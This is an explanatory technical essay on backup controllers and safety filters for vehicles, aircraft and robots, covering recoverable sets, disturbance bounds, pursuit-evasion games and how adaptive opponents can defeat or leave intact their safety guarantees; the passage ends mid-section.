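# What remains of a backup controller's safety guarantee when other agents, markets or opponents adapt

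## What a backup controller guarantees and what it assumes

A backup controller is a simple, trusted control program that takes over a machine or process when the program normally in charge comes close to causing an accident. It steers the system back to a state where it can stay safe and then, in most designs, returns control. Aircraft, cars, robots and spacecraft use backup controllers. Financial firms and exchanges follow similar rules, such as selling once prices fall past a threshold, and researchers have proposed backup controllers for advanced AI systems.

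A well-known example of a backup controller is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, then less than two years in service, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

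Engineers can sometimes go further than counting rescues and prove that a system with a backup controller never enters a dangerous state. The proof applies to a model, which consists of equations for the vehicle and a limit on whatever the equations leave out. For Auto GCAS, the surroundings that matter are terrain, which stays where the map shows it. But other drivers, traders and hostile pilots can watch a controller, work out when it takes over and change their own behaviour. An agent that can do this is an adaptive opponent, whether or not it means harm. How much of the proof still applies when one is present depends on what the proof assumes.

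### Two controllers and a switch

The standard design is the Simplex architecture. *S3A* (2012) describes its founding idea as "using simplicity to control complexity", and engineers have applied the architecture to remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. A nominal controller, which nobody has proved safe, pursues the task. It may be a neural network, a complex planner or a human pilot. The backup controller is simpler and has a safety proof, but it does the task badly or not at all. A safety filter sits between the two controllers and the machine. It checks each action the nominal controller proposes and changes or replaces it when safety is at stake. In the original Simplex design, the filter is a switch that either lets the nominal command through or hands control to the backup controller.

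Simplex is attractive because engineers can verify the backup controller and the switch once, then retrain or replace the nominal controller as often as they like without repeating the work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the guarantee holds only if the backup controller and the switch run correctly in every control cycle. The original design protects only against faults in the nominal controller, so an operating system fault that crashes the backup controller or the switch voids the guarantee. Simplex therefore protects against an untrusted component inside the machine, but accounts for untrusted parties outside it only through the model of the surroundings.

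The switch also needs a rule for handing control back. Some filters return control as soon as the danger condition clears, while others wait until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, for instance, keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

### From the failure set to the recoverable set

A state $x$ is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that is enough to predict what the system does next. The failure set $F$ contains the states that must never occur, such as those in which two cars occupy the same stretch of road. A system that is currently outside $F$ may still be unable to avoid entering it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but cannot brake in time.

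Safety for all time therefore requires a set that the system never leaves. A set is *forward invariant* under a controller if a system that starts in the set and follows that controller stays there forever. The backup set $B$ is forward invariant under the backup controller and contains no failure states. For a car, it may consist of the states in which the car is stopped in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup set may be a circle that it can fly in clear airspace. A spacecraft can use a set of safe orbits. A backup set is usually easy to find but too small for the system to do its normal work inside it.

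The recoverable set $R$ is larger. It contains every state from which the backup controller reaches the backup set without passing through failure. Let $\varphi_t(x)$ be the state after $t$ seconds of backup control starting from $x$, and let $T$ be the time allowed for the recovery. The definition in Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, then reads, with the symbols adapted:

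$$R=\{\,x:\ \varphi_t(x)\notin F\ \text{for all}\ 0\le t\le T,\ \text{and}\ \varphi_T(x)\in B\,\}.$$

A car heading for a wall illustrates such a set. If full braking slows the car by one unit of speed per unit of time, then at distance $D$ from the wall it can stop in time only if its speed is at most $\sqrt{2D}$. Faster states lie outside $R$, even though the car has not yet hit the wall.

Permanent safety follows by induction over the filter's checks. Suppose the system starts in $R$. At each check, the filter predicts the path the system would take under the nominal command until the next check. If that path avoids $F$ and ends in $R$, the filter allows the command. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over from the current state, which is in $R$ by the previous step. Its path avoids $F$ and reaches $B$, where the system then stays. Every state along this path is also in $R$, because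 the rest of the path is safe and leads to $B$. In both cases the system is in $R$ at the next check, so the same reasoning applies again.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) proves a general version of this result that holds for every nominal controller. The filter only has to preserve the option of running the backup controller, so the backup may never run.

In practice the trigger point, where the backup controller takes over, lies somewhat inside the edge of $R$. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule that shrinks the recoverable set by a margin computed from the state's maximum rate of change and the length of one time step. The system switches to the backup controller when the state leaves this smaller set. An outsider who knows the rule, or who has seen the system switch a few times, can estimate the trigger point.

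### Three filters built on the recoverable set

Finding the largest possible safe set takes too much computation for most systems with many state variables. Three current methods avoid this computation by simulating the backup controller while the system runs.

Backup Control Barrier Functions (Backup CBF) turn the recoverable set $R$ into a constraint on the control input. A control barrier function is a number $h(x)$ that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge, together with a rule limiting how fast it may fall as it approaches zero. Here $h(x)$ is the smallest safety margin along the simulated backup path, counting both the clearance from failure on the way and the depth inside the backup set at the end, so it is zero or positive exactly on $R$. At each instant, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the input closest to the nominal one among those that obey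 the rule, and applies it. The filter intervenes gradually and uses the simulated backup path only to locate the boundary of $R$.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced Model Predictive Shielding (MPS). At each check, MPS simulates one short interval of nominal control followed by the whole backup manoeuvre. If the simulated path avoids failure and ends in the backup set, MPS allows the nominal command. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. The original version assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic, so the simulated path matches the real one.

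The third method, gatekeeper, runs the same simulation for many possible switching times and selects the longest stretch of nominal control that still ends in a valid recovery. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the nominal controller alone wherever MPS does, and sometimes where MPS would intervene. In their highway simulation, the car's own lane is clear, a vehicle occupies the next lane, and the backup manoeuvre is a change to an empty lane beyond it. Gatekeeper used the nominal controller for the whole run, while MPS used it 67.5% of the time and Backup CBF 60.8%, and both changed lanes needlessly. Gatekeeper's extra freedom depends on a longer forecast. Its approved stretches averaged six seconds, and partway through one there may be no immediate recovery, only one that becomes available some seconds later. If another vehicle changes course in the meantime, that recovery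 may no longer be possible.

### What a disturbance bound adds and what it costs

No model is exact, so the stronger theorems add a term for everything the equations omit. van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, write the system as

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u+d,\qquad \|d\|\le \xi .$$

Here $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state, $f$ describes how the system moves by itself, $g$ describes how the control input $u$ affects it, and $d$ is the disturbance. The number $\xi$ is the disturbance bound. The disturbance includes wind, worn motors, and any effects of other agents' actions that the equations do not already describe. A robust guarantee means that the system stays safe under every disturbance within the bound.

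The cost appears in the recoverable set. Under disturbance, the real recovery departs from the simulated one, and van Wijk and colleagues bound the gap between the two after $\tau$ seconds by

$$\delta(\tau)=\frac{\xi}{L}\left(e^{L\tau}-1\right),$$

where $L$ limits how quickly neighbouring paths can separate. The filter then accepts a state only if the simulated path clears the failure set by a margin proportional to $\delta(\tau)$ and finishes correspondingly deep inside the backup set. Doubling $\xi$ doubles every margin, and the set of accepted states shrinks.

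The possible deviation also grows with time. In the example of a vehicle approaching a barrier, $\xi$ is 0.08 and $L$ is 1, so the formula gives a possible deviation of about 0.05 after half a second and 0.20 after 1.25 seconds. Allowing a longer recovery at first enlarges the accepted set, because more distant states can get back to safety. Eventually the set shrinks, because the prediction becomes too loose. If the backup controller pulls neighbouring paths together, a better formula applies and the possible deviation levels off.

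The recovery also works only for $\xi<1$, where $\xi$ is the strongest possible push on the vehicle's acceleration and 1 is the strength of full braking in this example. In the worst case, the braking left is $1-\xi$, so the highest safe speed at distance $D$ falls from $\sqrt{2D}$ to $\sqrt{2(1-\xi)D}$. This speed goes to zero as $\xi$ approaches 1.

Even a small disturbance can make a backup controller break its safety limit if the design ignores it. Van Wijk and colleagues simulated a spacecraft that must not rotate faster than 1 radian per second while an unknown disturbance of up to 0.1 radians per second squared acts on it. The standard Backup CBF exceeded the limit several times, while the version that accounts for the disturbance bound stayed within the limit.

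The bound on disturbances can also be too wide. Hsu and colleagues point out that a large enough set of disturbances can account for any recorded history. At the extreme, the model allows any next state. Such a model is never wrong, but if any failure state is within reach, it leaves no recoverable states. The choice of bound is therefore a claim about the world. Hsu and colleagues treat a safety guarantee as a list of operating conditions under which certain failures cannot happen, and those conditions include the behaviour of nearby agents.

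### Two cars on a road

Two cars travel in the same lane at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower needs 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². Its designers assume that the leader never brakes harder than 8 m/s². With speed $v$, reaction time $r$, follower's braking $b$ and the leader's greatest braking $a$, the follower needs a gap of

$$vr+\frac{v^2}{2b}-\frac{v^2}{2a}=10+40-25=25\ \text{m}.$$

The follower covers 10 m before its brakes act and 40 m while braking. The leader, braking as hard as the assumption allows, covers 25 m. The follower is faster throughout, so the gap is smallest when both cars have stopped. If the cars start at different speeds, the filter uses each car's own speed to calculate its stopping distance, and recalculates the gap as the speeds change.

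In the theorem's terms, failure is contact and the backup controller is the brake. The backup set contains the states where the follower is stopped behind the leader, and the recoverable set contains the states with a sufficient gap. At these speeds the trigger point is 25 m, and the disturbance bound is 8 m/s².

A hostile leader might wait until the gap is exactly 25 m and then brake at 8 m/s² to try to cause a collision. The follower still stops just short of him, as it would if he had braked that hard for an innocent reason. If he can brake at 10 m/s² instead, perhaps because he has better tyres, he stops in 20 m and the follower needs a gap of 30 m. With a gap of only 25 m, it hits him at about 7 m/s.

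The designers could widen the bound on the leader's braking. Allowing for 10 m/s² adds 5 m to the required gap. Allowing for a leader who stops dead raises the gap to 50 m, which is enough for any leader who does not reverse. A third driver can still defeat the larger gap by moving into it, and a larger gap gives her more room to do so. If she enters the lane 10 m ahead of the follower at the same speed, the follower has 10 m where it needs 25, without any braking by the original leader. The equations let the gap change only through the speeds of two cars, but her entry shortens it instantly. If she then drives on, the follower can drop back, but if she brakes at 8 m/s², the follower cannot stop in time.

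### Intent, and what other agents can still do

A backup controller's guarantee holds whatever an opponent's motives, as long as the disturbance the opponent causes stays within the assumed bound. *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (Abate and Coogan, 2020) defines robust invariance as a property that must hold for every disturbance signal, meaning every admissible history of values over time. An adaptive opponent may study the filter for months and choose each move in response to the last, but its moves on any given run still form one signal, and the theorem covers that signal if it stays within the bound. Hsu and colleagues make the same point by treating safety as a two-player game in which one player chooses the disturbance to cause a failure.

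This holds for robust guarantees but not for probabilistic ones. Under a probabilistic guarantee, the chance of failure is at most, say, one in a million, provided the disturbances come from a given distribution. An opponent doesn't draw his moves from that distribution and can deliberately choose a rare one. Hsu and colleagues warn that safety under these methods can fail when other agents take actions that the robot predicted were unlikely.

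Other agents can defeat even a robust guarantee by acting outside the bound it assumes, as the leader with the better tyres and the driver who cuts in both do. The risk grows when a system estimates its bound from experience. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that narrows its uncertainty as data arrive. This is sound for the quantities the paper has in mind, such as mass or damping, which are fixed numbers within known limits, but a driver's habits can change. If a driver brakes gently for a month, the follower may learn to keep a shorter distance, and the driver can then brake hard. Some filters tighten their assumptions about people according to observed behaviour, but Hsu and colleagues note that these filters usually lose the guarantee of safety for all time unless further assumptions about the people hold.

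An agent can also change what the backup action achieves. Suppose a fourth driver follows the follower at 10 m and takes one second to react. Even if both cars brake equally hard, he needs a 20 m gap to avoid a collision. The follower's emergency stop keeps it from hitting the leader, but the fourth driver hits it from behind. The brakes have worked as the model predicts, but standing still in the lane is no longer safe. Van Wijk and colleagues assume that the backup controller keeps the system inside the backup set under every disturbance within the bound, and the fourth driver breaks that assumption. Formally, one could treat him as another disturbance, but the remedy is different. Extra distance to the leader helps only if the follower uses it to brake more gently, which amounts to a new backup controller.

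The guarantee can also hold while the system becomes useless. A leader who slows down each time the follower reaches the trigger point can hold it to walking pace without ever braking harder than 8 m/s², and people who learn that a car always yields can exploit it in similar ways. The system can also become useless without anyone intending it. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, a robot has to travel down a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup manoeuvre is a retreat into a side pocket. Under Backup CBF and MPS, the robot retreated each time the obstacle approached, so it was never hit but never reached its goal. Under Gatekeeper, the robot waited out the first pass and then got through, but the obstacle's movements did not depend on what the robot did. An obstacle that set off whenever the robot left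 its pocket would be a harder test.

When operators can disable a filter, unnecessary interventions can lead them to switch it off and lose its protection. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They had test pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, they concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

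## Aircraft avoiding a hostile pursuer

A pilot trying to hit another aircraft watches it and changes course in response. A safety guarantee can still hold against such an adaptive opponent if engineers include him in the model from the start. They assume a speed and a tightest turn for him, suppose that he makes the best possible use of both, and work out the positions from which the other aircraft can still escape.

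The mathematics goes back to the homicidal chauffeur game, which Rufus Isaacs introduced in 1951, according to *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem* (Becker and Garcia, 2018). In the game, a car chases a pedestrian across open ground. The car is faster, but the pedestrian can turn on the spot. Isaacs called such contests differential games, because differential equations describe how the players move. Even for this small game, Antony Merz had found 20 qualitatively different solutions by 1971, depending on how the speeds and turning circles compare.

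### The safety value function

Let $\ell(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$. For two aircraft, it is the distance between them minus the distance that counts as a collision, so it is negative in the failure set. The evader steers with input $u$ and the pursuer with input $d$. The safety value function is

$$V(x)=\min_{\xi}\ \max_{u}\ \min_{0\le s\le T}\ \ell\big(x(s)\big),$$

where $T$ is the length of the game and $\xi$ is the pursuer's rule for responding to the evader. Any particular flight has a smallest margin, at the moment when the aircraft are closest. The evader tries to make this smallest margin as large as possible, and the pursuer tries to make it as small as possible. $V(x)$ is the margin that remains when both play perfectly from $x$.

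The pursuer can force a collision from any state where $V$ is negative, and the evader can prevent one from every other state. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) describes the region where $V\ge 0$ as the largest set of states from which some control can preserve safety for the time $T$ against the worst disturbance. A particular backup controller's recoverable set against the same pursuer lies inside this region.

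A computer finds $V$ by working backwards in short time steps of length $\delta$. With no time left to play, $V$ equals $\ell$. Each further step applies the rule

$$V_{\text{new}}(x)=\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u\min_d V_{\text{old}}\big(x+\delta f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f$ is the rate of change of the state. The program applies the rule at every point of a grid of states and repeats it until $V$ stops changing. As $\delta$ shrinks, the rule becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation.

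The comparison with $\ell(x)$ ensures that a collision counts even if the aircraft separate again. Without it, the evader could fly through the pursuer before time ran out, and the calculation would count this as an escape. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) handles this in its proof by letting the pursuer freeze the motion at the moment of collision.

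### Who knows what

The order in which players choose can decide a game. Suppose one person holds a car's steering wheel and another its gear lever. The first wants the nose to swing left and the second wants it to swing right. Let $u$ be $1$ for wheel left and $-1$ for wheel right, and let $d$ be $1$ for forward and $-1$ for reverse. Reversing swings the nose the other way, so it moves left at a rate proportional to $ud$, and whoever chooses second wins:

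$$\max_u\min_d\, ud=-1,\qquad \min_d\max_u\, ud=+1.$$

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin therefore had to decide what the pursuer knows. They gave him a *non-anticipative strategy*, which is a rule that maps the evader's inputs to his own. If two evader flights use the same inputs up to time $t$, his responses must also be the same up to $t$. The alternatives have drawbacks. If both pilots fixed their whole flight in advance, the model would not describe aircraft that react to each other. If the pursuer could see the evader's entire future flight, he would know more than any real opponent. Pilots who react to the current state would match real controllers, but that assumption is hard to turn into an equation.

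The pursuer thus sees the evader's present turn but none of its future ones. Knowing this in addition to the current state may make the computed danger region too large, but cannot make it too small. In the aircraft problem, the extra knowledge does not help him. Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, points out that each aircraft's turn enters the equations in a separate term, so one pilot's best turn does not depend on what the other is doing at that instant. In the car problem, the two inputs multiply each other, so the order in which they are chosen matters.

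A copy of the evader's software would not help the pursuer either, because the guarantee covers every sequence of turns within his limits.

### Two identical aircraft

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin tested their method on a problem that Merz (1972), in *The game of two identical cars*, had solved by hand. Two aircraft fly in a horizontal plane at constant speed, and each pilot controls only the rate of turn. Since only the relative position matters, the computation keeps the evader at the origin, facing along the first axis. Let $x_1$ be the pursuer's distance ahead of the evader, $x_2$ his distance to the side and $x_3$ the difference between the two headings. With speeds $v_e$ and $v_p$ and turn rates $\omega_e$ and $\omega_p$, the equations are

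$$\begin{aligned}
\dot x_1&=-v_e+v_p\cos x_3+\omega_e x_2,\\
\dot x_2&=v_p\sin x_3-\omega_e x_1,\\
\dot x_3&=\omega_p-\omega_e .
\end{aligned}$$

The terms $\omega_e x_2$ and $-\omega_e x_1$ appear because the whole scene rotates around the evader when it turns.

Mitchell (2007) gives numbers for the problem in the lecture slides *Dynamic Implicit Surfaces and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation*. Both aircraft fly at 5 units of distance per unit of time and turn at up to 1 radian per unit of time, so the tightest circle either can fly has a radius of 5 units. Any approach within that same distance counts as a collision. The pursuer's speed and turn limit serve as the disturbance bound.

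The backward computation starts from the collision states and adds every state from which the pursuer can force a collision. This region extends far ahead of the evader and hardly at all behind it, because the evader is always moving forward. If the pursuer is behind on the same heading and the evader matches each of the pursuer's turns, $x_3$ stays at zero and the equations reduce to $\dot x_1=\omega x_2$ and $\dot x_2=-\omega x_1$, where $\omega$ is the shared turn rate. These equations describe a rotation, so the distance between the aircraft never changes.

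A pursuer who approaches head-on is far more dangerous. In the version that Mitchell published in 2020, where the collision distance is half the turning radius, the region of unavoidable collision reaches about 2.9 turning radii ahead of the evader, nearly six times the collision distance. On flights that start at the edge of the region, both aircraft turn as hard as they can, in the same or opposite directions, except during stretches when the pursuer flies straight. At the region's forward tip, turning left or right is equally good for the evader.

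Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin also checked their computed region against Merz's solution. Over about 240,000 exact points on the boundary, the average error was below 3% of a grid cell and the largest was about one cell. The errors can go either way, so the computed region may be slightly too small, and a filter built on it needs some extra margin. Mitchell reports that Andre Platzer found a circular step in their proof, and that the version in Mitchell's 2002 thesis works with a slightly weaker claim.

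The 2007 slides show a safety filter that uses the danger region. The pursuer always turns towards the evader, which is trying to fly east. When the pursuer is about to enter the region, the filter changes the evader's turn to keep the pursuer out. A pursuer that knows the trigger point can use it to push the evader off course indefinitely, but it cannot cause a collision.

The calculation assumes that the evader can see the pursuer's exact position and heading. If it sees only the position, it must allow for the worst heading and treat an aircraft almost three turning radii ahead as a threat, even one that is flying away. Jahanshahi and Chen handle imperfect measurements by estimating the likely error from recorded runs and adding it to the safety margin. Their guarantee then holds with a chosen probability, provided the recorded runs and the future run are statistically interchangeable.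 A pursuer who learns to confuse the evader's sensors after the recordings end could break that condition.

### A race to a refuge

A smaller game shows how much the safety guarantee depends on the pursuer's assumed limits. An evader is 100 m from a refuge and moves at 10 m/s. Her pursuer is 150 m from the refuge, and she assumes his top speed is 12 m/s. Both can turn instantly, and he catches her if he touches her before she is inside. She needs 10 s to reach the refuge, and he needs at least 12.5 s if her assumption is correct.

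An evader who can reach the refuge before her pursuer may still be caught on the way. *Efficient Algorithms for Open-Loop Reach-Avoid Games*, by Zhou, Ding and colleagues, shows that she must reach every point on her path before he can. For example, a pursuer with a top speed of 8 m/s stands 10 m in front of her, on the straight line to the refuge. He needs 11.25 s to reach the refuge. She could get there sooner, but she would run into him if she took the straight path.

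With the original numbers, this cannot happen. After $t$ seconds of running straight, she is $100-10t$ metres from the refuge and he is at least $150-12t$ metres from it. The distance between them is therefore at least

$$(150-12t)-(100-10t)=50-2t\ \text{m},$$

which is never below 30 m during her 10 s run. If he heads directly for the refuge, he is exactly 30 m away when she enters. She cannot improve on this by taking longer, so the value function at the start is 30 m. She could announce her route beforehand and it would do him no good. Zhou and colleagues study games of this kind, in which one side commits to its whole path and the other responds. Such a plan is cautious, but when it succeeds, it succeeds against every response within the assumed limits.

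If the pursuer's true top speed is $w$ instead of 12 m/s, he can get within $150-10w$ metres of her by the time she arrives. This margin is 20 m at 13 m/s and zero at 15 m/s. The theorem doesn't apply above 12 m/s, but from this starting position she still reaches the refuge safely if his top speed is below 15 m/s. At 16 m/s he can reach the refuge in 9.4 s and wait for her at the entrance, so her safe arrival is no longer guaranteed. Even if he keeps to 12 m/s for the first two seconds, giving her no sign that he can fly faster, he can still get there before her.

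Some guarantees cover an opponent whose strength has no known limit, but they are weaker. Krstic (2024), in *An offender–defender safety game*, writes that against an unrestricted offender the defender can at most expect safety to degrade gracefully. The depth of the violation then has a limit that grows with the strength of the attack. Such a limit is useful when a small violation is tolerable, as when two airliners pass slightly closer than the rules allow. It does not help the evader at the refuge, who is either caught or not.

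### Conservatism, computation and several pursuers

A filter designed for a hostile opponent who plays perfectly will sometimes intervene against one who is neither hostile nor perfect. It can be similarly overcautious about unknown quantities in the model. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin note that their method lets an uncertain parameter change from moment to moment in the most harmful way. This may be far too pessimistic for a parameter such as an aircraft's mass, which is constant or changes slowly.

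Computation limits the method more severely. With 100 grid points along each axis, the two-aircraft problem, which has three variables, needs a million points. A second pursuer adds three variables and raises the number to a trillion. In 2005 Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin described problems with four or five variables as slow but feasible, and in 2020 Mitchell still gave that as the limit of direct computation. *LevelSetPy* (2025) moves the work to graphics processors, but the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

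Much of the difficulty comes from having an opponent. Mitchell cites an analysis of a linear system with a billion variables and no inputs, while his example of progress on linear systems with opposing inputs has twelve variables. Engineers who need more variables often train neural networks to approximate the value function. This loses the exactness of a grid computation, and the result still depends on the assumed opponent.

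Checking each pursuer separately avoids the larger computation, but Mitchell warns that it misses cases in which several pursuers coordinate to herd an evader into a position from which it cannot escape. Suppose an evader stands on a narrow road with one pursuer 100 m to the left and another 100 m to the right, all three equally fast. It can run from either pursuer alone forever, but the two together will catch it. On open ground, Casini and Garulli (2022) find in *A two-pursuer one-evader game with equal speed and finite capture radius* that two pursuers as fast as the evader can catch it only from some starting positions.

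Pairwise checks fail on the road because the evader escapes each pursuer by running towards the other. They are enough when the same fixed plan works against each pursuer. In the refuge game, the evader can run the same straight line even if a second pursuer starts 150 m from the refuge and moves at up to 12 m/s. Neither pursuer can come within 30 m of her, however well they coordinate. A backup controller that always flies the same manoeuvre can therefore be checked against one pursuer at a time, but it cannot use escapes that depend on reacting to what the pursuers do.

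### When every agent assumes the worst

Worst-case reasoning runs into another problem when many agents apply it to one another. Two cars are driving toward each other on a road just wide enough for both. If each car's filter must allow for the other car steering into its path, and the cars are too close to stop, neither filter can find a safe command, even though the cars would pass safely if both kept right.

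*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (Lederer, Noorani and Krause, 2025) studies this problem for groups in which each agent knows everyone's state but not what the others are about to do. Each agent's filter looks for commands that meet a safety condition whatever the others choose, and picks the one closest to the nominal command. If even one agent finds and uses such a command, the condition holds for the whole group at that step, but there may be no such command for any of them. In a simulation of two agents pulling a shared mass on springs, the worst-case filter usually found a command, but it mostly failed when an agent came close to the position limit.

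When the worst-case search fails, the agents fall back on commands close to a joint policy that they already know to be safe. Each agent therefore always has a command to follow, but safety is guaranteed only if every agent follows its own. A hostile agent could steer the group into a state where the search fails for everyone and then ignore the fallback. The guarantee is also probabilistic, because random noise can push the system past any limit. Lederer and colleagues limit their method to small groups, since every agent must know the full state and the worst-case search quickly becomes harder as agents are added. In their collision-avoidance simulations with two to four agents, safety violations became more frequent as the number of agents grew.

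### Why airliners assume cooperation

Engineers have also treated ordinary air traffic as a pursuit game. *A Problem of Collision Avoidance*, a report in NASA's archive, models a Boeing 727 as the evader and a small Piper as the pursuer. Treating the Piper as a pursuer covers the worst its pilot could do by accident, though nobody supposes the pilot is hostile.

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin applied their danger regions to radar records from the centre that controls high-altitude traffic over northern California and Nevada. For each pair of aircraft whose flight plans might conflict, they played the game twice, once with each aircraft as the pursuer, and counted any approach within five nautical miles as a collision. In about 1,600 cases, the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. Its caution caused so few false alarms because controllers already keep cruising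 aircraft far apart. The test shows that the regions work as an alert system, but no aircraft in the records was trying to hit another.

The same caution would be much more disruptive near airports. Airliners on parallel approaches may fly less than a mile apart, and a sudden turn by either could leave the other no time to escape. A filter that guarded against such turns would break off one approach after another.

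The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) that airliners carry makes milder assumptions. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and projects their current motion forward. If a collision looks likely, it orders the pilot to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that their orders are in opposite directions. TCAS relies on the other aircraft having a working transponder and on its pilot not manoeuvring to defeat the order. When it coordinates two aircraft, it also relies on both crews to comply.

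That reliance can fail without any hostility. In July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS ordered a Russian airliner to climb and a cargo Boeing 757 to descend. The Russian crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board both planes.

ACAS X, the family of systems designed to succeed TCAS, uses a probabilistic model of the other aircraft. Its designers compute a table of advice in advance by working backwards in time, much as in the calculation of $V$. But they average over the other aircraft's possible accelerations, while the calculation of $V$ uses the worst one. The table balances the risk of collision against needless alerts. This approach suits indifferent or cooperative traffic, but not a hostile pilot.

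### The X-62A dogfights

Mock dogfights come closer to the hostile case. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, describes in *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) how developers loaded AI pilots onto the X-62A, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base in California in December 2022. By the Department of Defense's count, the X-62A made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, when it flew against a human-piloted F-16 (DefenseScoop, 2024).

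The main backup was a human safety pilot. According to Edwards Air Force Base, safety pilots on board the X-62A could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. In Simplex terms, the AI was the nominal controller and the safety pilot was both the switch and the backup controller. Breaking Defense (2024), citing a DARPA video, reports that the team also encoded safety algorithms for the AI pilot and had other fail-safes.

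Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, deputy commandant of the Air Force's Test Pilot School, says in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that the X-62A test flights progressed from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones and then to nose-to-nose engagements. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that, according to DARPA, the AI broke none of the training rules that codify safe and ethical flying.

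If the aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who first noticed a fault at that range would have had almost no time to disengage the AI and turn away, so safety depended on both aircraft already being on courses that would miss. The F-16's pilot was trying to win a mock fight while following his own training rules, so the clean record is weak evidence of safety against a pursuer who wants a collision.

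## Robots and Go programs trained against a simulated opponent

A four-legged robot's motion takes 36 variables to describe, far too many for computing the safety value function on a grid. Engineers sometimes train an opponent instead. One neural network learns to keep the robot safe while another learns to make it fail, and the engineers treat the trained opponent as the worst case.

The exact value function covers every opponent within the disturbance bound. A trained opponent is only one of them, and training may have missed a stronger one. Go programs can show how much this matters, because researchers have repeatedly trained new attackers against programs that had learned to beat earlier ones.

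### How ISAACS trains a backup controller

*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trains three neural networks together in simulation. The fallback policy is a backup controller that maps the state $x$ to a control input $u$. The disturbance policy outputs a disturbance $d$ within the bound. The critic estimates $Q(x,u,d)$, the smallest safety margin the system will have from the next state onwards if both policies keep running.

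Training runs in episodes. The simulator draws a starting state, plays the two policies against each other for 20 seconds of simulated time and records every step. The critic then learns from the recorded steps. Suppose a step led to the state $x'$, where the policies would choose $u'$ and $d'$. The critic's estimate for that step moves towards the target

$$y=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(x')+\gamma\min\{\ell(x'),\,Q(x',u',d')\},$$

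where $\ell$ is the safety margin and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. If $\gamma$ were exactly 1, the target would be the smaller of the margin at $x'$ and the smallest margin after it. That is the rule of the grid computation, with the critic's estimate in place of a stored table. A lower $\gamma$ gives more weight to the present margin.

Training shifts the fallback policy towards inputs for which the critic predicts a larger margin, and the disturbance policy towards disturbances for which the critic predicts a smaller one. Early in training, both policies choose partly at random so that they also try moves that do not yet look best. The disturbance policy updates more often than the fallback policy, so it stays close to the best reply to the current fallback policy. This arrangement imitates the exact game, in which the opponent responds to the control input.

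A fallback policy trained only against the latest opponent could learn to beat that opponent but do badly against others. ISAACS therefore keeps a leaderboard of fallback and disturbance policies from earlier stages of training. From time to time it adds the current pair, plays the fallback policies against the disturbance policies and drops the worst performer on each side. Each new episode draws its opponent from the leaderboard, favouring those that win more often.

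Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot car on a straight road with five obstacles. Five numbers describe the car's state, so they could solve the game on a grid of 91 million cells and compare the trained policies with the exact ones. Against the exact worst-case opponent, the fallback policy failed from 10.4% of the states from which the best possible controller stays safe. The trained opponent was weaker than the exact one. The fallback policy survived against it in 12% of the states from which the policy fails in the true worst case, so anyone judging safety by those simulated games would have called these states safe. Policies trained against random disturbances did much worse than ISAACS as the disturbances grew.

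### Checking every disturbance while the car drives

Because the trained networks make such errors, Hsu and colleagues do not rely on them for the guarantee. They use the fallback policy only to suggest a recovery, which they then check against every disturbance within the bound.

At each control step, the filter simulates the nominal controller's proposed command for one step and the fallback policy for $H$ more, with no disturbance at all. This gives a reference path. The filter then computes a simple feedback rule that steers the car back towards the path whenever something pushes it off. Finally, it works out how far the car could stray. If $R_\tau$ is the set of all possible deviations at step $\tau$, the next set is

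$$R_{\tau+1}=A_\tau R_\tau\oplus B_\tau D\oplus E_\tau .$$

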